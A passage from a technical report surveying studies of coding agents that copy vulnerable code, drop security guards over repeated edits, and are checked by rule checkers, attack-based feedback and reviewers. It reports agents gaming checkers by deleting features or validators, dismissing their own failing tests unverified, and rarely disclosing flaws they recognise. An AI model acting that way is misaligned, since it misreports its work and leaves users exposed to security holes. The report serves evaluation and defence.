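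Sorting tasks by their official weakness type would not fully solve this. The catalogue lists a task from Home Assistant, software for controlling household devices, as information exposure, but a missing access check caused the exposure. The original feature served the error log as a static file. The program's login check did not apply to static files, so anyone on the network could read the log, which might contain sensitive data.

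Fable 5.1 was also the only combination to solve this task. Before making any edits, the agent read the code that handles logins and serves static files, and noted that "static paths bypass the view auth check". It then served the log through a page that required a login. The check it needed already existed elsewhere in the project, and the agent found it by reading files that the request had not mentioned.

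## How flaws spread and protections erode over successive changes

Reading existing code helped an agent secure Home Assistant's error log, but it can also lead an agent to copy a flaw. Suppose the billing application already has a receipt endpoint that doesn't check whether the customer requesting a receipt owns it. An agent that uses this endpoint as a model for the PDF download will probably leave out the check too, and the next agent will have two unguarded endpoints to copy.

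Protections can also erode because software goes through hundreds of changes, and in each one an agent may drop a guard that the request does not mention. In a long session, compaction may also have removed the rule requiring that guard from the agent's context.

### Copying flaws from nearby code

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in the security of the surrounding code. In 96 of the tasks, the agent wrote a new web application, such as a bid tracker for a silent auction, from a description of what it should do. Neighbouring folders contained up to five finished applications, which the new one did not depend on and the prompt did not mention. The researchers prepared working secure and insecure versions of each finished application, and also ran every task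 without any of them. A result counted as a success only if it passed all the functional and security tests.

Compared with no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the success rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbours raised it by an average of 4.4 points. Both effects appeared in all three agents, which used Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3. Secure neighbours raised the rate most for GPT-5.6 Sol, by 9.0 points.

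Flaws mainly led to more flaws of the same kind. The neighbours' flaws had little effect on the new application if they could not occur in it. When the researchers planted one kind of flaw at a time and told the agents to follow the existing style, that kind became more common in the new code. Of the seven kinds tested, the three that increased most were poorly protected credentials, cross-site scripting, and path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Incorrect authorization was also tested but was not among those three.

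The effect was much larger in 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, including the video tool FFmpeg and the smart-card library OpenSC. Sun and colleagues removed code where the project once had a memory-safety flaw, which lets a program read or write outside the memory set aside for its data. The agent had to fill the gap from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the project followed a secure pattern in one task of each pair and an insecure pattern in the other. The researchers then compiled the project and ran it on an input known to trigger the old flaw.

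Across five models, the share of secure results averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when the surrounding code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91.0 to 42.0 percent. In one OpenSC task, a neighbouring file contained similar code for building a file path. GPT-5.6 Sol copied the bounds check when that code had one and left it out when it didn't. The attack succeeded only when the check was missing.

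The 35.4-point gap is between secure and insecure surrounding code, so the comparable figure for the web applications is 7.8 points, not 3.4. Sun and colleagues suggest that the C and C++ gap is larger because agents had to read the surrounding code to do those tasks. The choice of tasks may also contribute, since each is set at a place where developers had already made a mistake and there was similar code to copy. The result shows that copying can have a strong effect, but 20 pairs from five projects are too few to show how strong it usually is.

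Instructions changed the amount of copying in the C and C++ tasks without ending it:

| Instruction added to the task | Gap between secure and insecure surroundings (points, range over five models) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 25–49 |
| Follow the repository's structure and code style | 39–55 |
| Be careful not to bring in existing bugs, or follow good security practice | 11–32 |

With the general security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time when the surrounding code was secure, but only 68.0 percent of the time when it was insecure. Fixing the existing flaws therefore gave new code protection that the reminder alone did not.

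Xu and Wu's remedy for outdated instruction files could spread flaws, because a similar instruction to follow existing code made agents copy more of them, as the middle row shows. In the web tasks, that instruction also made agents copy more good protections. A team can reasonably ask for a consistent style if it already knows that its existing code is secure.

Agents could often recognise the flaws they had copied. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable C and C++ code written by three agents and asked each agent whether its code contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9 percent of cases. In separate copies of the same conversations, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way, and 76.5 percent of the answers cited other code with a similar flaw. Agents' explanations of their own work are weak evidence by themselves, but the controlled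 comparison supports these explanations.

The agents rarely warned about the flaw without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in its closing message in 11.8 percent of vulnerable results and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9 percent, while the other three models never did. This is a good reason for a separate review step, which also improved security in Kabanov's experiment. But the recognition rate does not show how useful such a review would be, because the researchers asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable and did not measure false alarms.

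Sun and colleagues expect copied flaws to become templates for further copies. Their web tasks offer some support, since five neighbours had a stronger effect than one when agents were following the existing style. However, each run covered a single change, so they did not test whether the number of flaws grows over successive changes.

### Whether fixing a flaw prevents the next one

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents that have fixed a vulnerability avoid repeating it in later tasks. The study used 14 sequences of small Python tasks. Each sequence began with a task on which the agents had written working but insecure code. The agent saw the failing security tests and tried to fix the code, succeeding in 85.7 percent of cases. After up to six unrelated tasks, it received two more tasks that were open to the same type of vulnerability.

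After a vulnerability was fixed, agents in a new session wrote the same type again in 26.7 percent of runs. Agents that had never seen the earlier failure wrote it in 27.5 percent of runs, so the fix made no measurable difference. Each session starts with a fresh context window, and no agent recorded the fix in its instruction file or memory without being asked.

Continuing in the same session, with the fix still in view, helped agents only with very similar work. Their rate of repeating the flaw fell from 36.7 to 13.9 percent on a variant of the original problem, but did not fall on a different problem with the same type of flaw. Notes had a similar limitation. Agents wrote one in 28 of 36 cases when asked, but 13 of the 28 notes tied the lesson to the original task's own functions or fields.

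Guo and colleagues also tested whether written guidance could replace the lesson. They gave it to agents that had not seen the earlier failure:

| Guidance | Runs with the vulnerability (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 27.5 |
| One-line security reminder | 25.3 |
| All 218 of OWASP's secure coding principles | 24.2 |
| Only the relevant OWASP principles | 23.3 |
| The relevant principle, restated for this class of code | 16.7 |
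| Guidance written for the task itself | 6.9 |

The published principles did not measurably help, although 14 sequences are too few to rule out a small benefit. They covered the vulnerability in 19 of the 27 later tasks, so missing information explains only part of the problem. An agent given a general principle must still work out where it applies and what to check. The restated version specified both and clearly improved the results.

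The PRECEPT system automates this restating. It revises the published principles in response to an agent's own failures and keeps a revision only if it helps in new runs. With the resulting library, the rate of repeated vulnerabilities fell to 11.5 percent. On other function-sized tasks, the share of working code that was secure rose from about 80 percent to at least 97 percent.

The gains disappeared when the agent worked in whole repositories. On tasks from SusVibes, a benchmark built from old vulnerabilities, Codex had a secure pass rate of 6.9 percent with or without the library. Guo and colleagues examined 30 test tasks where the code worked but was insecure, and about half required knowledge of how the project enforces security, such as Wagtail's permission rules. The agent also made most of its edits long after it had last opened a principle from the library. A general library is therefore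 unlikely to protect project-specific invariants.

All the main experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, in three harnesses. A more capable model might apply a general principle more reliably, but it would still start a new session without the earlier fix unless something had saved it.

### Repeated edits to the same code

In the SCAFFOLD-CEGIS study, Chen and colleagues started with 24 single-file programs that already contained defences, such as protection against SQL injection. A model then revised each program ten times in response to requests for new features, better performance, stronger security, or vaguely defined improvements, which made 96 chains of edits per model.

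A scanner that looks for known patterns found more flaws at the end than at the start in 43.7 percent of the chains run with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The rate was 52.8 percent when the requests were for features and 28.6 percent when they were for security. This breakdown is approximate, because the rates for the four equal-sized groups average 41.0 percent instead of 43.7.

In an earlier experiment, asking for security also did not reliably improve it. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* reports that only 27 percent of rounds with security-focused prompts produced a net improvement in security, and most of these were among the first three of ten rounds.

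Chen and colleagues also ran the chains with three other models from before 2026. They counted only critical and high-severity flaws, so the results are not comparable with GPT-4o's, which included minor ones. The share of chains that got worse was 10.5 percent for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The average number of serious flaws fell slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, so some programs improved while others became less safe.

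A scanner may miss the removal of a safety check. When a user asked to "simplify the code", a model deleted the function `validate_user_input`. The scanner reported nothing new because the program still passed input to the database in a safe form, but the program had lost one layer of defence. In another case, when asked for an administrator shortcut, the model added a way to bypass the permission checks.

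The researchers counted such losses by having a second language model compare the security problems in the first and last versions. With GPT-5-Nano and no safeguards, these problems increased in 12.5 percent of chains. When the researchers rejected every edit that caused a new scanner warning, the figure was 20.8 percent. They suggest that a clean scan encouraged the model to make larger rewrites. However, the difference is between 20 and 12 of 96 chains, which could be chance, and the figure was 12.5 percent when edits also had to pass tests. It is clearer that scanning did not prevent the losses.

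The full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system lowered the figure to 2.1 percent. Before each edit, it lists the program's validation functions, permission checks and other defences, and it rejects a new version that removes the important ones. Keeping these defences therefore no longer depends on the user mentioning them.

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) tracked individual protections through repeated repairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote configuration files for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud servers and storage. Automatic checks reported any errors, and the model revised the file up to five times. The researchers searched 5,968 of these sequences for security checks that passed in one version and failed in the next.

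The share of sequences that lost a protection depends heavily on the counting method, because a single check can apply to several resources, such as two storage buckets. The inclusive count is 13.8 percent, but it can include sequences in which a check passed for one bucket and failed for the other all along. The strict count is 3.3 percent and includes only sequences in which a check went from passing for every resource to failing for every resource. It misses a file in which only one of two buckets loses its encryption, even though that bucket's data is then exposed. The true rate is probably between the two.

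Restructuring was the main cause of lost protections on either count. It accounted for 79.0 percent of the revisions that lost a protection on the inclusive count and 68.4 percent on the strict one, far more than the direct deletion of a security setting. Revisions that lost a protection on the inclusive count changed an average of 140 lines, compared with 54 for the others. Later revisions restored 36.6 percent of the lost checks.

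The average share of checks that passed rose from 73.2 percent in the first version to 83.4 percent after four repairs, so the files became safer overall. But the repairs also broke some protections that had worked, and a team that tracks only the average would miss those losses.

Repeated edits also make code harder to follow. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents extended their own programs step by step, and the average number of heavily branched functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. The benchmark did not measure security, but an ownership check inside such a function is probably easier for the next agent to overlook.

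### Broken features and lost security

Benchmarks with several requests in a row often report a secure pass rate, which can fall simply because less of the code works.

*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang et al., 2025) reports enough detail to separate functional decline from lost security. Its benchmark, MT-Sec, turns each of 792 single requests into three conversations of three requests each. "Expansion" adds functionality step by step, "editing" revises earlier instructions, and "refactoring" asks for a better structure. Each conversation has the same end goal as the original request, and its final code is checked with the same tests. The table shows results for GPT-5 in Codex, with the first and last columns calculated from the published rates.

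| Form of the task | Code works (%) | Works and is secure (%) | Working solutions that are secure (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single request | 65.2 | 50.1 | 77 |
| Refactoring | 58.7 | 43.9 | 75 |
| Editing | 50.0 | 35.6 | 71 |
| Expansion | 44.9 | 29.0 | 65 |

Most of the decline came from agents producing less working code. In expansion tasks, the share of tasks with secure, working code fell by 21.1 points, while the share with working but vulnerable code rose only from 15.1 to 15.9 percent. Among working solutions, the secure share fell from 77 to 65 percent, although some of that drop may reflect which tasks the agent still solved. In refactoring tasks, the secure share of working solutions hardly changed.

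The extra text in a longer conversation does not explain the decline. On part of the benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct and secure code 58 percent of the time when two unrelated requests came before the real one, and 56.8 percent of the time with a single request. It scored 38.7 percent in expansion tasks, where the requests built on each other.

Restating the security requirement helped a little, but no model regained its single-request score. In expansion tasks, o4-mini's rate of correct and secure code rose from 30.6 to 35.5 percent when the final request included a description of the risk and how to avoid it. The gain was smaller when the description was in the first request or in all three. In some conversations that included the description in every request, a model wrote the right protection early and then broke it while trying to improve it.

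In another experiment, closer to how coding agents work, six models returned edits to the existing program instead of rewriting it in full. All six produced correct and secure code less often, and code that worked but had a vulnerability more often. For o4-mini, the share of working but vulnerable code rose from 14.5 to 19.2 percent.

Rawal and colleagues tested only the final code, so a failed security test could mean that the model removed a guard or that it never wrote one. Their models date from 2025 or earlier, and the two studies of repeated repair did not test the leading models of 2026 either, so most of the evidence that security declines over successive edits comes from older models. The finding that models copy nearby security flaws does come from leading 2026 models.

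*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found functional decline in current agents. It tested ten, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 73 features that had grown over two to ten stages in real projects. Each agent received one stage at a time, built on its own earlier code, and never learned whether it had passed the hidden tests. Across all agents, success fell from 62.7 percent at the first stage to 28.5 percent for the whole feature. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, falling from 83.6 to 49.3 percent.

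Agents that had passed every stage so far passed the next one 70.1 percent of the time, with no downward trend, so the drop does not mean that they got worse as they went along. At these rates, an agent would pass all stages of a three-stage feature 0.627 × 0.701 × 0.701 ≈ 31 percent of the time. Most of the drop comes from agents having more chances to fail and rarely recovering afterwards. Earlier defects contributed to 72.9 percent of failures at later stages, and after failing a stage, agents did not notice the error 94.9 percent of the time.

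Breaking something that already worked was much less common. Among runs in which the new behaviour worked at every stage, 7.3 percent had lost some of it by the end. Among runs whose finished feature worked, 3.3 percent had damaged behaviour that existed before the feature. Both figures leave out runs that had already gone wrong, where agents may do more damage. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) uses a different measure and reports that 11.4 percent of requirements that had passed failed a later check. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), weaker agents tended to miss early requirements, while the strongest more often failed on corrections and regressions.

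None of these three benchmarks reports a separate result for security. Agents may be even less likely to notice a missing guard than an ordinary defect, because the next feature usually works without it. A failing test might not alert them either. In 367 of the stages that Wang and colleagues analysed, the agent finished with one of its own tests failing. It dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present in 321 of them, but it had checked this by running the test on the earlier code in only 23.

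## Tests and rule checkers that run before review

Before anyone reviews an agent's change, a team can run the project's tests and rule checkers on it and send any failures back to the agent. Rule checkers are programs outside the model that compare a change with the project's stated rules and report violations. These checks work whether or not the agent read, remembered or tried to follow the rules. But someone first has to turn each rule into a program that matches what the rule means.

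### From a written rule to a program

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that automatically turns an instruction file into checks. It first splits the file into separate instructions and keeps the headings above each one, because "Use pytest" under the heading "Backend" should not apply to the rest of the project. A language model rewrites each instruction to make sense on its own and sorts it by what a check would have to examine. Claude Code then writes a short Python program for each rule that a program can test. Developers can read and edit these programs before use.

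The checks run while the agent works. Some intercept a forbidden command before it executes, and others examine the code or the links between modules. When a check finds a violation in the code, it returns the rule, the file and usually the line, and the agent tries again.

Suppose the billing application's AGENTS.md contained this rule: "Only `billing/staff.py` may call `find_invoice`. Other code must use `find_for_user`, which returns an invoice only to its owner." A check for it could be this short:

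```python
import ast

def check(path, source):
    if path == "billing/staff.py":
        return []
    return [
        f"{path}:{node.lineno}: use find_for_user, not find_invoice"
        for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source))
        if isinstance(node, ast.Attribute) and node.attr == "find_invoice"
    ]
```

If an agent moved the shared loading code into `billing/helpers.py`, the check would report the exact line. But it would miss the problem if the agent put the helper in `billing/staff.py` and the customer page imported it from there, and Bob could then read Alice's invoice. A second check on imports would catch that import. Neither check would detect the removal of the owner comparison from `find_for_user` itself.

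Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. The reports and requests came from older versions of the projects, so a model generated an AGENTS.md instruction file for each project from its documentation and settings. ContextCov turned the 12 files into 788 checks. An agent running GPT-5.2 had the project's instruction file in every run, and in two of the three set-ups it also received up to five rounds of feedback.

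| Feedback to the agent | Final changes with no violation (%) | Issues resolved (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| Comments from a second model | 50.3 | 52.3 |
| ContextCov's checks | 88.3 | 57.3 |

The 88.3 percent figure is generous because the same checks provided the feedback and the score. It shows that the agent could usually fix what the checks reported, but some checks did not match their rules. When Sharma ran the checks on the projects' existing code, reviewers judged 82.8 percent of a sample of 384 reported violations to be real. A false report may lead an agent to change correct code.

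Rules about commands and module structure were the easiest to enforce. By ContextCov's own measure, none of the violations left at the end involved these rules. Rules about purpose or responsibility are harder to enforce. For example, the editor VS Code has a rule that one component must not use another's storage keys, but no simple pattern in the code identifies which component a key belongs to. ContextCov uses a language model to check such rules, in 93 of its 788 checks, and issues a warning instead of blocking the change.

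"Customers see only their own invoices" is also a rule of this kind. To check it with a simple program, a team has to restate it as a narrower rule about code, as in the `find_for_user` example, which covers less than the original.

ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers throughout the project. Sharma argues that developers can correct an overly strict check but may never notice a violation that a lenient one missed. Strictness can also do harm, as when Codex broke Dhuri's applications by applying a vague rule broadly.

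### Repairing a violation or deleting the feature

An agent can satisfy a checker without doing what the developer wanted. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) used CodeAssure, a commercial checker that Wynter's own company develops, to measure how often this happens.

The experiment used 30 small pull requests for ten open-source projects. Each pull request added a feature, and 25 contained a total of 31 planted defects. A few defects could be found from the code alone, such as a renamed function whose callers still used the old name. Most broke a project rule, for example by printing to the console from service code or by adding a command without its required test.

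Claude Code worked on each pull request five times with each of three models. In one set-up, it worked alone, with an instruction to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems. In the other, it received the checker's findings, which gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair but not the fix itself, and it could try a second time if any findings remained. A run counted as a repair only if every planted defect was gone, the code compiled and the feature was still there.

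| Model | Repaired alone (%) | Repaired with findings (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46 | 90 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45 | 93 |

The findings helped most with rules that were not visible in the code. Without findings, the models fixed nearly all the defects that were. On pull requests that broke an architectural or process rule, they succeeded in 5 to 19 of 45 runs without findings and 35 to 45 with them, before the compile test. Much of the difficulty was therefore in discovering the rule, since even the smallest model could usually fix a violation once it knew which line broke which rule. Sonnet with findings succeeded in twice as many runs as Fable without them, at about a fifth of the cost.

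Agents working alone often removed a defect by deleting the new file that contained it, which also removed the feature. This is a false repair, because a test that looks only for the violation counts it as a success. Such a test would have given Fable alone a success rate of 80 percent instead of 45. To prevent false repairs, CodeAssure reports a deleted file as a new violation. Wynter also ran the experiment with this deletion check turned off:

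| Model | Feature removed when working alone (of 125 runs) | With findings, deletion check off | With findings, deletion check on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Findings did little to stop Sonnet and Haiku from removing features when the deletion check was off. When it was on, agents mostly rewrote the faulty code instead.

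The deletion check covers only whole files, so agents could still delete code within a file. In two of the Python pull requests, the new feature was a validator, code that rejects bad input, and it relied on an import that the project's rules prohibited. In 21 repairs across all the set-ups, the agent kept the file but removed both the import and the validator, and no other code did the validator's checks. Wynter found these cases only by inspecting the changes afterwards. A checker that enforces rules about structure can cause an agent to remove a protection, unless another check requires the protection to stay.

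An incomplete checker report can also mislead an agent. One pull request broke four calls to a function, but the checker reported only one of them. Haiku fixed only that call in four of five runs, although it had fixed all four every time without the checker. The two larger models fixed all four either way.

When a pull request had no defect, agents working alone usually changed it anyway. Haiku edited the code in 16 of 25 runs, while Sonnet and Fable edited it in all 25, and Fable removed the feature in five. With the checker, which reported nothing, no agent changed any code. The comparison is not quite fair, because the agents working alone were told to review the code, while those with the checker were told only to fix reported problems.

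Wynter also ran nine free analysis tools, including Semgrep and SonarQube, on the same pull requests. Together they found 8 of the 31 defects, while CodeAssure found all 31, though it reported some only in part. But Wynter configured CodeAssure with each project's rules, including the kinds of rule that the defects broke, and ran the free tools without them. The gap measures the value of encoding a project's rules, not the quality of the product. Several of the free tools accept custom rules, so a team could encode its own rules in those tools.

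Real projects are unlikely to have such a complete set of rules, so their gains would probably be smaller. Wynter reduced the risk of bias by defining how to score each defect before running any agent, and published the outcome of every run. But outsiders can see the agents' changes only under a confidentiality agreement, so they can't easily check the scoring.

### Returning a working attack to the agent

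A security checker can also run the agent's code and try to attack it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FALCON, a system that does this and returns any successful attack to the agent.

Suppose an agent has written a function that returns an uploaded file by name. A language model writes a script to attack it. The script puts a file containing a unique marker outside the uploads folder, then requests that file with a name such as `../../marker.txt`. FALCON runs the script in an isolated environment and records what happens. If the marker appears in the function's output, an attacker could use the function to read files outside the folder. The agent receives the input, the recording and the reason the behavior counts as a violation, and revises its code. This can repeat for up to five rounds.

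Twenty-one fixed detectors check the recording for signs of a successful attack, and a language model judges the cases they can't settle. The script itself does not state the correct result. GPT-5.2 judged recordings more accurately than source code, at 88.0 percent versus 61.2 percent on a set of cases with known answers. FALCON also discards scripts that fake a result, for instance by printing the marker themselves. It rejected 11.4 percent of scripts for this or related reasons.

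Le and colleagues compared FALCON with other kinds of feedback on 119 short programming tasks, using GPT-5.4-mini and hidden tests. After five rounds, FALCON raised the share of programs that were both correct and secure from 61.3 to 86.6 percent. Feedback from CodeQL, a tool that analyses code without running it, added 6.7 points. Feedback from a model that read the source code added nothing, although its own ratings of the programs rose by 16.0 points. As with deleted features, the agent satisfied the checker without making the code safer.

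The gains were much smaller in whole repositories. On the 186-task version of SusVibes, FALCON raised the secure pass rates of four models by 3.2 to 5.0 points, averaged over three harnesses. GPT-5.4 gained the most, from 20.3 to 25.3 percent. Its functional pass rate rose from 68.8 to 71.0 percent, so about 36 percent of its working solutions were secure, up from 29 percent. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts, because Le and colleagues did not give the agents without FALCON the same number of additional rounds on SusVibes.

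FALCON can report a flaw only if one of its scripts triggers it. Even then, it can miss an access violation, because its authorization detector looks for protected data reaching a user whom the task describes as unauthorized. A request for a PDF button does not mention that Bob may not download Alice's invoice. A script could log in as Bob and receive the invoice, and the detector would have no basis for reporting a violation. The judging model might still flag the download, but it would have to infer a rule that the task does not state.

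### Whether agents can write the checks

Teams could avoid much of this work if agents wrote reliable checks themselves. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can, using 291 requirements from 13 Python projects. An agent received one requirement in ordinary language, the repository and a working implementation. It had to write checks for the requirement and inputs to run them on.

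Zhong and colleagues then ran the checks on several versions of the code. One version broke the requirement in a way that the project's original tests did not catch. The others met the requirement, and at least one of them differed from the version the agent had seen. They called the checks faithful if the checks rejected the faulty version and accepted all the others.

| Agent | Faulty version rejected (%) | A valid version rejected (%) | Faithful checks (%) |
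| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 81.8 | 23.0 | 61.9 |
| GLM-5.3 in OpenCode | 74.2 | 15.1 | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | 66.7 | 26.8 | 45.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 65.3 | 20.6 | 50.2 |

No agent wrote faithful checks for more than 63 percent of the requirements, and adding test versions could only lower that figure. Poor test inputs explain a minority of the failures. When the researchers substituted inputs known to expose the fault, the checks from three of the four agents still missed most of the violations they had missed before.

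The agents tended to copy the behaviour of the code they were given, despite instructions to treat the requirement as the standard. When the researchers repeated the experiment on 100 of the tasks but gave the agents the faulty version to work from, the share of faithful checks fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. For Claude Opus 5, it fell from 52 to 21 percent. When a check rejected the faulty code, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually concluded the check was wrong.

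An agent that drops the owner check and then writes tests has the same problem. The code now returns Alice's invoice to Bob, and the agent's tests may well treat that as correct. For a refactoring, a team can reduce this risk by having the agent write the tests first, while the owner check is still in place, so that tests copied from the code's behaviour help to preserve it. This doesn't help with a new endpoint, which has no existing behaviour to copy.

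### Why missing authorization is hard to detect

Tools that analyse source code are good at finding some flaws. SQL injection, for example, is a flaw in any application, so toolmakers can write one set of rules for each programming language, which the tool uses to trace text from a request to a database command.

A missing ownership check gives a tool nothing similar to trace. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke et al., 2026) gives the example of an endpoint that looks up an invoice by its number. The lookup is a flaw only if no other code, such as middleware, has already limited callers to their own invoices. Even then, it would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents. The intended policy is often not written anywhere that a tool could read.

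Duarte and colleagues built BAC-Bench to test detectors on 30 publicly disclosed access-control flaws in 25 open-source web applications. The benchmark includes the code before and after each fix. CodeQL and Semgrep found none of the 30 flaws, although Semgrep issued 6,398 warnings about the vulnerable versions. An agent running the model MiniMax-2.5 found three when asked to audit each repository. It usually ended its audits early, using an average of 59 of its 200 permitted turns, although the applications had a median of 220 endpoints.

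The ABSENTIA system found 19 of the flaws with the same model. It maps the application's endpoints and assigns them to the model one at a time. For each endpoint, the model writes a rule that should always hold, such as "only the account that owns an invoice receives it". It then looks for the code that enforces the rule and tries to describe a request that breaks the rule but that the endpoint would accept. If it can, ABSENTIA reports the endpoint.

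Going through the endpoints one by one was enough to raise the number of flaws found from 3 to 18. Writing down the rules first as well revealed only one more flaw, but reduced the average number of reports per application from 119 to 77.

Many of those reports are still wrong. A second model confirmed 51 percent of a sample, and a human security reviewer who checked a smaller sample confirmed 42 percent. ABSENTIA correctly stopped reporting 17 of the 19 flaws once the developers had fixed them. An audit cost a median of $44 and as much as $316 for the largest application. After a new commit, the system could reuse earlier results for a median of 37 percent of endpoints, which makes repeated audits somewhat cheaper.

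FLINT, which Yang and colleagues used to find the 112 flaws described earlier, combines a language model with conventional program analysis. The model lists each access to stored data and quotes any code that seems to protect it. A separate program then works out where the values in the quoted check come from and whether the check runs on every path to the data. FLINT relies on the model to identify accesses and decide which need protection, but not to decide whether a check protects them. This is how it found the flaw in the token-deletion endpoint, where the check compared callers with their own details.

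FLINT can also compare similar endpoints in the same application, which is how it found the unguarded undelete endpoint in the Mattermost plugin. An application's existing guards can therefore serve as the policy when no written one exists.

Yang and colleagues tested FLINT on 69 endpoints for which they had a vulnerable version and the developers' fix. They compared it with Semgrep and with other methods that all used the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The percentages are averages over 35 repositories.

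| Method | Vulnerable versions flagged (%) | Fixed versions flagged (%) | Only the vulnerable version flagged (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semgrep | 17.1 | 16.2 | 1.0 |
| The model, given the endpoint's code | 46.7 | 11.1 | 36.7 |
| FLINT | 85.2 | 27.2 | 62.8 |
| Codex CLI | 97.1 | 22.9 | 74.3 |
| Claude Code | 91.9 | 12.3 | 79.6 |

The two ordinary coding agents did better than FLINT, even though Yang and colleagues had improved FLINT while running it on these same endpoints. The agents' results also look far better than the 3 of 30 on BAC-Bench. The studies used different models and flaws, but the agents probably also did better because Yang and colleagues told them which endpoint to examine. A check that runs on a proposed change has a similar advantage, since the change narrows the search. The check still has to cover every endpoint that uses the changed code, because an edit to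 a shared helper such as `load_invoice` can affect many of them.

Another of their tests comes close to measuring whether detectors notice a preservation failure. The researchers damaged the guard in correct fixes, for example by requiring a weaker permission or by logging a failed check and continuing. Of the 31 endpoints damaged this way, Codex CLI flagged 30, Claude Code 27 and FLINT 24. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

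FLINT's main advantage is that a false explanation is unlikely to change its verdict. Yang and colleagues supplied 2,926 fabricated claims that some piece of code was a guard, and none led FLINT to approve an access that they knew to be unprotected. This could matter if the agent that wrote a change also explains why it is safe. The drawback is that FLINT produces many reports. In five whole applications, it reported a definite problem in 49 percent of 786 endpoints. The researchers read its 24 highest-ranked reports and judged 8 to be real or plausible, 7 to be minor and 9 to be wrong.

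### Testing the invoice rule with a second user

These detectors have to infer who may see an invoice. The billing team already knows, so it can write the rule as a test that sends Bob's request. The version of this test in the first section tried only the invoice page, but a wider one can try every address that contains an invoice number:

```python
def test_bob_is_refused_alices_invoice():
    log_in("bob")                              # alice owns 1041
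    for route in app.routes:
        if "<invoice_id>" in route.path:
            url = route.path.replace("<invoice_id>", "1041")
            response = send(route.method, url)
            assert response.status in (403, 404), url
```

Like the narrower version, this test passes before the agent's clean-up and fails after it. The audit page doesn't cause a failure because it refuses Bob, who is not on the accounting staff. When the test fails, it prints the address `/invoices/1041`, so the agent has a specific request to reproduce, as it would with FALCON. If another agent later adds a PDF download at `/invoices/<invoice_id>/pdf`, the loop includes it automatically, so the test can also catch an omission failure.

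The test misses endpoints that take the invoice number from a form instead of the address. It also accepts an endpoint that deletes the invoice and then returns an error, unless the team adds a check that the invoice still exists. Duarte and colleagues note that testing with several accounts requires a running application, an account for each role and a way to put the application into the right state. A small team may be able to set this up for invoices but not for every kind of record.

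Bob's test can also pass for the wrong reason. He gets a 404 if invoice 1041 is missing from the test data, or if an agent deleted the invoice page to make the test pass. The existing test where Alice requests her own invoice fails in both cases, so the team needs to run both tests together. The team should also prevent the agent from editing either test, as Wynter did with the projects' rule files.

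## How well reviewers catch flaws in proposed changes

After a change passes the tests and rule checkers, a colleague, another agent or both usually review it. Reviewers see a description of the change and a diff, which lists the added and deleted lines. They can often open the rest of the repository too, but have to work out which files matter.

Some lost guards are visible in the diff. When the agent cleaned up the invoice page, the owner comparison would have appeared as a deleted line, though surrounded by other deleted lines that really were duplicates. The clinic's booking site is harder. Its diff might look like this, with a minus sign before each deleted line and a plus sign before each added one:

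```diff
+def sorted_appointments(clinic):
+    return sorted(find_appointments(clinic), key=lambda r: r.time)
+
 def patient_page(clinic, patient):
-    rows = find_appointments(clinic, patient)
-    return render(sorted(rows, key=lambda r: r.time))
+    return render(sorted_appointments(clinic))
```

The guard is inside `find_appointments`, which the agent did not edit, so the diff doesn't show it. The only sign of trouble is that the new call leaves out `patient`, and a reviewer has to open the unchanged function to learn what leaving it out does. An omission failure such as the unguarded PDF download is even harder to see in a diff, because no check was deleted and the reviewer has to know that other invoice pages have one.

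### Reviewing 265 changes that introduced flaws

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on flawed changes that real projects had merged before anyone reported the flaws. Their benchmark, SecPRBench, has 265 such changes from nine projects written in C, C++ or Rust, including Firefox, OpenSSL and SQLite. Nearly all introduced a vulnerability, and seven were failed attempts to fix one. The median change touched four files and 173 lines.

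To build each case, an agent started from the published fix and traced the code back to the change that caused the problem. The researchers then tried to confirm this by running the same attack on the program before the change, after the change, and after the fix. The attack had to work on the second version and fail on the other two. Automated checks, mostly of this kind, confirmed 217 cases, and people judged the other 48.

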